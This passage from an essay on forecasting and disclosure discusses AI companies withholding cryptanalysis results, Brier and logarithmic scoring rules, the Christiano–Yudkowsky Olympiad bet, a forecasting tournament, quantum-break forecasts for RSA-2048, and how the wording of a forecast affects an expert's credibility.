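The statement also says that OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can find them too and that the secret may not last long. If three other groups each had an independent 30% chance of finding them in any year (an invented figure), the chance that none of them succeeded would be 0.7³, or 34%, after one year and only 4% after three. Secrecy would then help organisations that can migrate quickly, but would barely help those that will finish in 2030.

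### Whether to slow the research

The reported request to pause went further than withholding results. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, treats withholding results and pausing research as separate questions in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate on disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People have good reason to trust an encryption scheme only after experts have tried hard to break it, and mathematical discoveries may not stay within one country or a few companies.

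Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in public confidence, but her argument doesn't depend on that stake. A stronger objection is that the companies' work could be stolen, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could do so. If American companies are far ahead, an adversary could steal research it could not yet produce itself, and a pause would delay the adversary too. If adversaries are close behind, a pause gains little and leaves defenders knowing less about what to replace first. Outsiders don't know how large the lead is or how well the companies protect their work, so they can't easily settle the disagreement.

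In July, Matthew Green made a related case for continuing, quoted in Willison (2026). He argued that the world is already choosing new encryption, so this "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at finding weaknesses. The argument is strongest for the new schemes, which engineers can still change before everyone depends on them. The decision to replace RSA and elliptic curves has already been made, so further attacks on them would mainly affect how fast people switch.

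### Choosing how much to reveal

An expert with a dangerous result has roughly four choices.

| Choice | Who can check the claim | Effect on public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tell only the people who can act | Only those people | None at first, but the public may feel deceived if the secret leaks |
| Announce a deadline without details | Nobody outside, so they must judge by the speaker's record and behaviour | Depends on trust the speaker already has, and rumours are likely |
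| Publish a sealed or provable claim | Specialists can check the part it covers | Better than a bare warning, though most people must rely on the specialists |
| Publish everything | Any specialist | Strongest, but attackers learn the method |

Private notice works well when a few companies can protect everyone else, for example by updating the main web browsers. The warning becomes harder to keep secret as more people need to know, and silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

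Sealed claims vary greatly in what they prove. Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed on its lattice results, posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from a text but very hard to reverse. He could later have revealed the title to show that he had known it. But Aaronson recounts how Michael DeBono used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before computing the hash. Even then, the hash would have proved only that he knew the title, not that the paper was correct.

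Researchers can best prove that an attack already works, without revealing how, by breaking a new key that sceptics have created. In the 1500s, Italian mathematicians similarly proved that they could solve cubic equations by solving problems set by their rivals. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that outsiders can easily verify an attack that recovers keys within hours. A claim to have made an attack somewhat faster is harder to verify. Even with a machine-checked proof, an expert has to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem.

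A challenge wouldn't suit the December findings if, as VandeHei reports, the companies haven't yet broken anything. A challenge would also reveal which scheme is weak. The companies could instead let independent cryptographers read the work in confidence and publish a verdict. Anthropic had shown outsiders its lattice results in advance, but rumours followed. Aaronson didn't understand why the company hadn't published that paper once the rumours began, since it posed no imminent danger.

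Someone who has to withhold the reasons can still commit to a date for revealing them. With an invented forecast, a cryptographer might write:

> I think there is about a 20% chance that by the end of 2028 someone will be able to forge digital signatures that use 256-bit elliptic curves. I am withholding my reasons because they would help attackers. Two cryptographers from outside my company have checked them and will publish their own assessment next month. I will publish the full work in January 2029, so please replace these signatures before then.

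OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date for publishing their findings, so outsiders don't know when they can check whether "not an immediate threat" was a fair description.

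## Scoring and revising the judgement

People can check Gidney's forecast on a known date, unlike the AI companies' warning. But the outcome will be weak evidence about whether 10% was a good estimate, even if a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists by then, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

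People can still judge whether Gidney defined the event clearly, used the evidence available in 2026 and did better than others who answered the same question. If he made enough forecasts, they could also check his calibration.

### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is surprisal in different units. Lower scores are better under both rules.

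| Forecast | Brier, event doesn't happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.357 | 1.20 |

Under either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe. If a forecaster's credence is *q* and she states *p*, her expected Brier score is

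*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*. With a credence of 10%, she can expect a score of 0.09 if she says 10%, 0.10 if she says 0% and 0.13 if she says 30%.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) mentions the Brier score together with mean absolute error, which uses the plain difference instead of its square. Under mean absolute error, the same forecaster can expect an error of 0.18 if she honestly says 10%, but only 0.10 if she says 0%. Grading experts this way would reward them for saying 0% for every event they think is unlikely.

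The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for tiny probabilities. If an event happens, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1% and one in a million are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but the logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8. The logarithmic rule is therefore better for grading a physicist who calls a disaster nearly impossible, although a single bad miss can outweigh years of good forecasts.

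### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose one forecaster gives every event on a long list a 10% chance, another gives every event 3%, and the first is right. Whenever an event happens, the evidence shifts in her favour by a factor of 0.10/0.03, or about 3.3. Whenever one doesn't, it shifts slightly against her, by a factor of 0.90/0.97, or 0.93. Averaging the logarithms gives the typical evidence from one event:

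0.1 × ln(0.10/0.03) + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.97) ≈ 0.053.

The total has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, to favour her at odds of 20 to 1. If she is right, that takes 3.0/0.053, or nearly sixty, independent events on average. If the 3% forecaster is right, it takes about eighty to reach the same odds in that forecaster's favour.

Even after sixty events, luck can make the less accurate forecaster look better. If six of them happen, the evidence favours the forecaster who said 10% by about 24 to 1. If only three happen, it favours her rival by about 2 to 1. But even if 10% is right, there is a 14% chance that three or fewer will happen.

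A specialist who made five suitable forecasts a year would need more than eleven years to reach sixty, and the forecasts would have to be independent. Forecasts of a CRQC by 2029, 2030 and 2031 are nearly the same forecast. Even Gidney's more than 90% forecast of a one-in-a-trillion error rate before 2030 isn't independent of his 10% forecast, because an attack would also need very low error rates. It is still a useful early check on his reasoning, because if no group gets close, he was probably too optimistic about the barrier he expected to be overcome first.

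### The Olympiad odds

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students try to solve six problems over two days. In 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful, looked for a near-term question on which their forecasts differed and settled on whether an AI would win an IMO gold medal by 2025.

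*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and work under time limits like those for human contestants. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano's first estimate was below 4%, but he raised it after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal.

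The deadline caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, months after that year's contest. In a comment on the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet on the narrower wording, because that was what he had predicted.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. According to the company's description, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also reached gold level. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

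| | Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 |

Both thought an AI was unlikely to win gold, so both scored badly when one did. Yudkowsky did better because he had given the outcome twice the probability, which is worth one bit of evidence. Christiano had agreed to this in advance, and calculated that he would gain only about an eighth of a bit if no AI won gold, since it is weak evidence when an unlikely event doesn't happen.

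One bit of evidence would normally double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's. A commenter thought this far too much for a question neither man had put much effort into, and preferred a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that a much smaller update was reasonable, since the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man more than their theories of AI. I think he is right, and that the evidence favours Yudkowsky but can't show that either man is well calibrated.

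Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. He defined this as problem 6, but substituted problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The substitution applied in 2024, when a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 neither company's model solved problem 6. Christiano's second forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0016, although it came from the same view of AI as the first.

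### The forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the Olympiad question to a much larger group of 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views about the long-term dangers.

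By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI, three of which are scores that language models reached on standard tests.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
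| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these four events were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains most of each result, so together they are closer to one independent event than to four.

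The experts' optimism about technology made their forecasts less accurate on other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' error was again larger. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so comparing them only on AI would give the wrong impression of their general skill.

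Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. In a small sample, such a rule can score better than accurate probabilities. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens. In that case, a forecaster who said 0% every time gets a better Brier score than one who said 10%. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that even the median beat the no-change rule.

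The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term warnings to trust. They found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of risks by 2100. A link may still exist, since 38 questions over three years are a small test of forecasts to 2100. More questions resolve in 2030.

### Mosca's one in seven

In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. On 1 December 2026, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed RSA-2048 as unbroken. The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored by then had 896 bits, and it was factored on ordinary computers. The site estimates that factoring a 2048-bit number by the same method would be about 35 billion times harder.

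If "by 2026" means before the year began, the event didn't happen, at least in public. If it means by the end of the year, a few weeks remain, and a public quantum break in that time is extremely unlikely. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* estimated in 2025 that an attack would take a million noisy qubits running for a week. That was a twentieth of the qubits in the company's 2019 estimate, but still far beyond any existing machine.

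If the findings that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding led to a break of RSA-2048, people would still have to decide whether it counted towards Mosca's forecast, which was about quantum computers. Bernstein's forecast of a secret quantum break by 2029 is also hard to score, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the break had happened if it stayed secret.

Assuming there was no break, Mosca's Brier score is 0.02 and his logarithmic score is 0.15, which are both good. A rival who had said 1% would have scored slightly better, but the evidence favours the rival by only about 1.2 to 1, so it would be wrong to call Mosca's estimate either a false alarm or a success.

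His second date will be a better test. His two estimates together imply that, if nobody broke RSA-2048 by 2026, the chance of a break by 2031 was

(1/2 − 1/7) / (6/7) = 5/12, or about 42%.

His 2015 figures imply this, but he may well have changed his mind since. Forecasts that differ greatly are easier to compare. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) cites a statistical model that gave less than a 5% chance of a quantum computer factoring an RSA-2048 number before 2039, and an expert survey that gave 50% by 2037. A break by 2037 would favour the survey by at least 10 to 1, while no break by then would favour the model by about 2 to 1.

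### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. Participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and he told some of them an outcome. Those participants gave it a higher probability than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

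Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked students to estimate the chances of various events. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Forecasters can therefore misremember their own forecasts without meaning to deceive.

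If no CRQC exists by 2030, many people will probably feel that this was always obvious and that 10% was alarmist. If one does exist, 10% will look complacent because the falling qubit estimates of 2026 will seem like an unmistakable sign. A dated record of the forecast protects against both mistakes. It should include the reasons as well as the number, because people can also forget how strong the opposing arguments once seemed.

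### When the unlikely event happens

An audience's opinion of a forecaster also depends on how the forecast is worded. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told 291 people about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist said either that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 km, that there was a "20% likelihood" of this, or both, in either order. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km.

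Credibility fell in every group, most after "unlikely" and least after the number alone. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" also did significantly worse than the number alone, so adding a number after the word did little to protect the expert's credibility. Putting the number first seemed to help, at least when participants judged how correct the forecast had been. "About a 10% chance, so unlikely" may therefore be safer than "unlikely, about 10%".

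In two further experiments with floods and forest fires, Jenkins and colleagues found that ranges of 10–30% and 15–25% preserved credibility about as well as a single figure. This offers some reassurance to experts who fear that giving a range will make them look incompetent. However, the wording had no clear overall effect on participants' hypothetical decisions about evacuation or insurance.

Jenkins (2018) proposed that people judge a forecaster by whether the directionality of a phrase matches the outcome. If this is why forecasters lose so much credibility when an event they called "unlikely" happens, they should gain extra credibility when it doesn't happen.

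Collins and Mandel tested this with a financial adviser's forecast about a share price, first on 258 people and then on 601. When the price rose despite a forecast that it probably wouldn't, participants found an adviser who had given a number more credible than one who had said "unlikely", but they preferred the one who had said "unlikely" if the price didn't rise. The wording made no difference when the adviser had forecast that a rise was likely.

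This gives experts an awkward incentive to be vague. In the larger experiment, giving a number had an advantage of 0.80 standard deviations after a surprise, and using a word had an advantage of 0.46 after the expected outcome. If the same effects applied to a 10% event, an expert who cared only about reputation would gain an average of 0.9 × 0.46 − 0.1 × 0.80, or about 0.33 standard deviations, by saying "unlikely" instead of giving a number. The calculation is rough, because the experiments used chances of 20% and 25%, but it suggests that vague words can improve an expert's reputation on average. An expert who gives a number may have to accept slightly less credit when the expected outcome occurs.

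Participants in the second experiment also took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average, so some of them must have read it very loosely or carelessly. They seemed to treat the forecast mainly as advice. After Collins and Mandel controlled for whether the implied recommendation had turned out well, the accuracy of the stated probability was barely related to credibility. They recommend giving forecasts as numbers and advice as a separate, reasoned argument.

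### A nearer deadline

Forecasters can seem to change their minds when only time has passed. This was the point of the joke about Aaronson being 35 a decade ago and 45 now. A forecast for a fixed date and a forecast for "the next few years" can even move in opposite directions.

In the earlier example, one expert's hazard rate is 1% in the first year and rises by one percentage point every year. Two years pass without a machine or any surprising news.

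| Question | Answer in 2026 | Answer in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen within the next four years? | 10% | 17% |
| Will it happen by 2030? | 10% | 7% |

The first answer rises because the next four years now include later, more promising years, and the second falls because half of the time has gone. The expert's view has not changed. If in 2028 she still gave a 10% chance of a breakthrough by 2030, she would have become more optimistic about the technology.

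The passage of time explains only part of the change in Aaronson's tone. He wrote that he updates on new developments because "it would be insane not to". During 2025, several kinds of hardware passed 99.9% fidelity for two-qubit gates, which led him to take companies' plans for 2028 and 2029 more seriously. Listeners could separate the effect of these results from the effect of passing time more easily if he had given a probability for the same date before and after the results.

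In a comment on the same post, Gidney warned him against inferring too much from the absence of unpleasant surprises. In one Google experiment on storing ordinary bits, rare events such as cosmic rays caused about one error in a million, until engineers reduced this to one in ten billion. A related experiment that protected full quantum bits had about one error in a thousand, so ordinary errors would easily hide the rarer kind.

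### Changing one's mind in public

Valsorda opened his April 2026 essay by saying that his position had changed within a few months and that he wanted to justify the change publicly. He called his unpublished draft wrong, moved his deadline from 2035 to 2029 and listed the evidence that had appeared in the meantime. He also acknowledged that the predictions he was relying on might prove wrong in ten years.

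Readers can follow this change of advice, but they can't tell how much his probability changed. He thought non-experts could no longer justify a figure below 1%, which is consistent with his own estimate rising from 0.5% to 2% or from 5% to 20%. The advice mattered more to his readers, but anyone who wants to score his judgement in 2030 has no number to use.

The security writer Bruce Schneier left even less to score, because he withdrew a prediction without replacing it. In a note added to *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, Schneier (2015) said he no longer stood by his prediction that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away. The NSA was acting as if they would come much sooner, and he deferred to its expertise. Withdrawing the figure openly and giving the reason was better than quietly deleting it.

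A complete revision gives the old figure, the new one and the evidence between them, all for the same event and date. It should also allow for the time that has passed. The expert in the table might write in spring 2028:

> In spring 2026 I gave a 10% chance that a quantum computer able to break 2048-bit RSA would exist by 2030. No such machine has appeared, so without other news I would now say 7%. I have raised my estimate to 15% because two teams have since run long computations on a hundred logical qubits, which I had not expected before 2030.

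Experts can go further and announce before the evidence arrives how they will respond to it. Christiano wrote in 2022 that an Olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, from 25% to 40%. Because he gave gold an 8% chance, consistency also required a small change in the other direction if no AI won it. As with the asteroid's chance of impact, his average probability afterwards had to equal the 25% he started with:

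0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × *x* = 25%.

This gives *x* ≈ 23.7%, so four contests without a gold should have lowered his estimate by a little over one percentage point.
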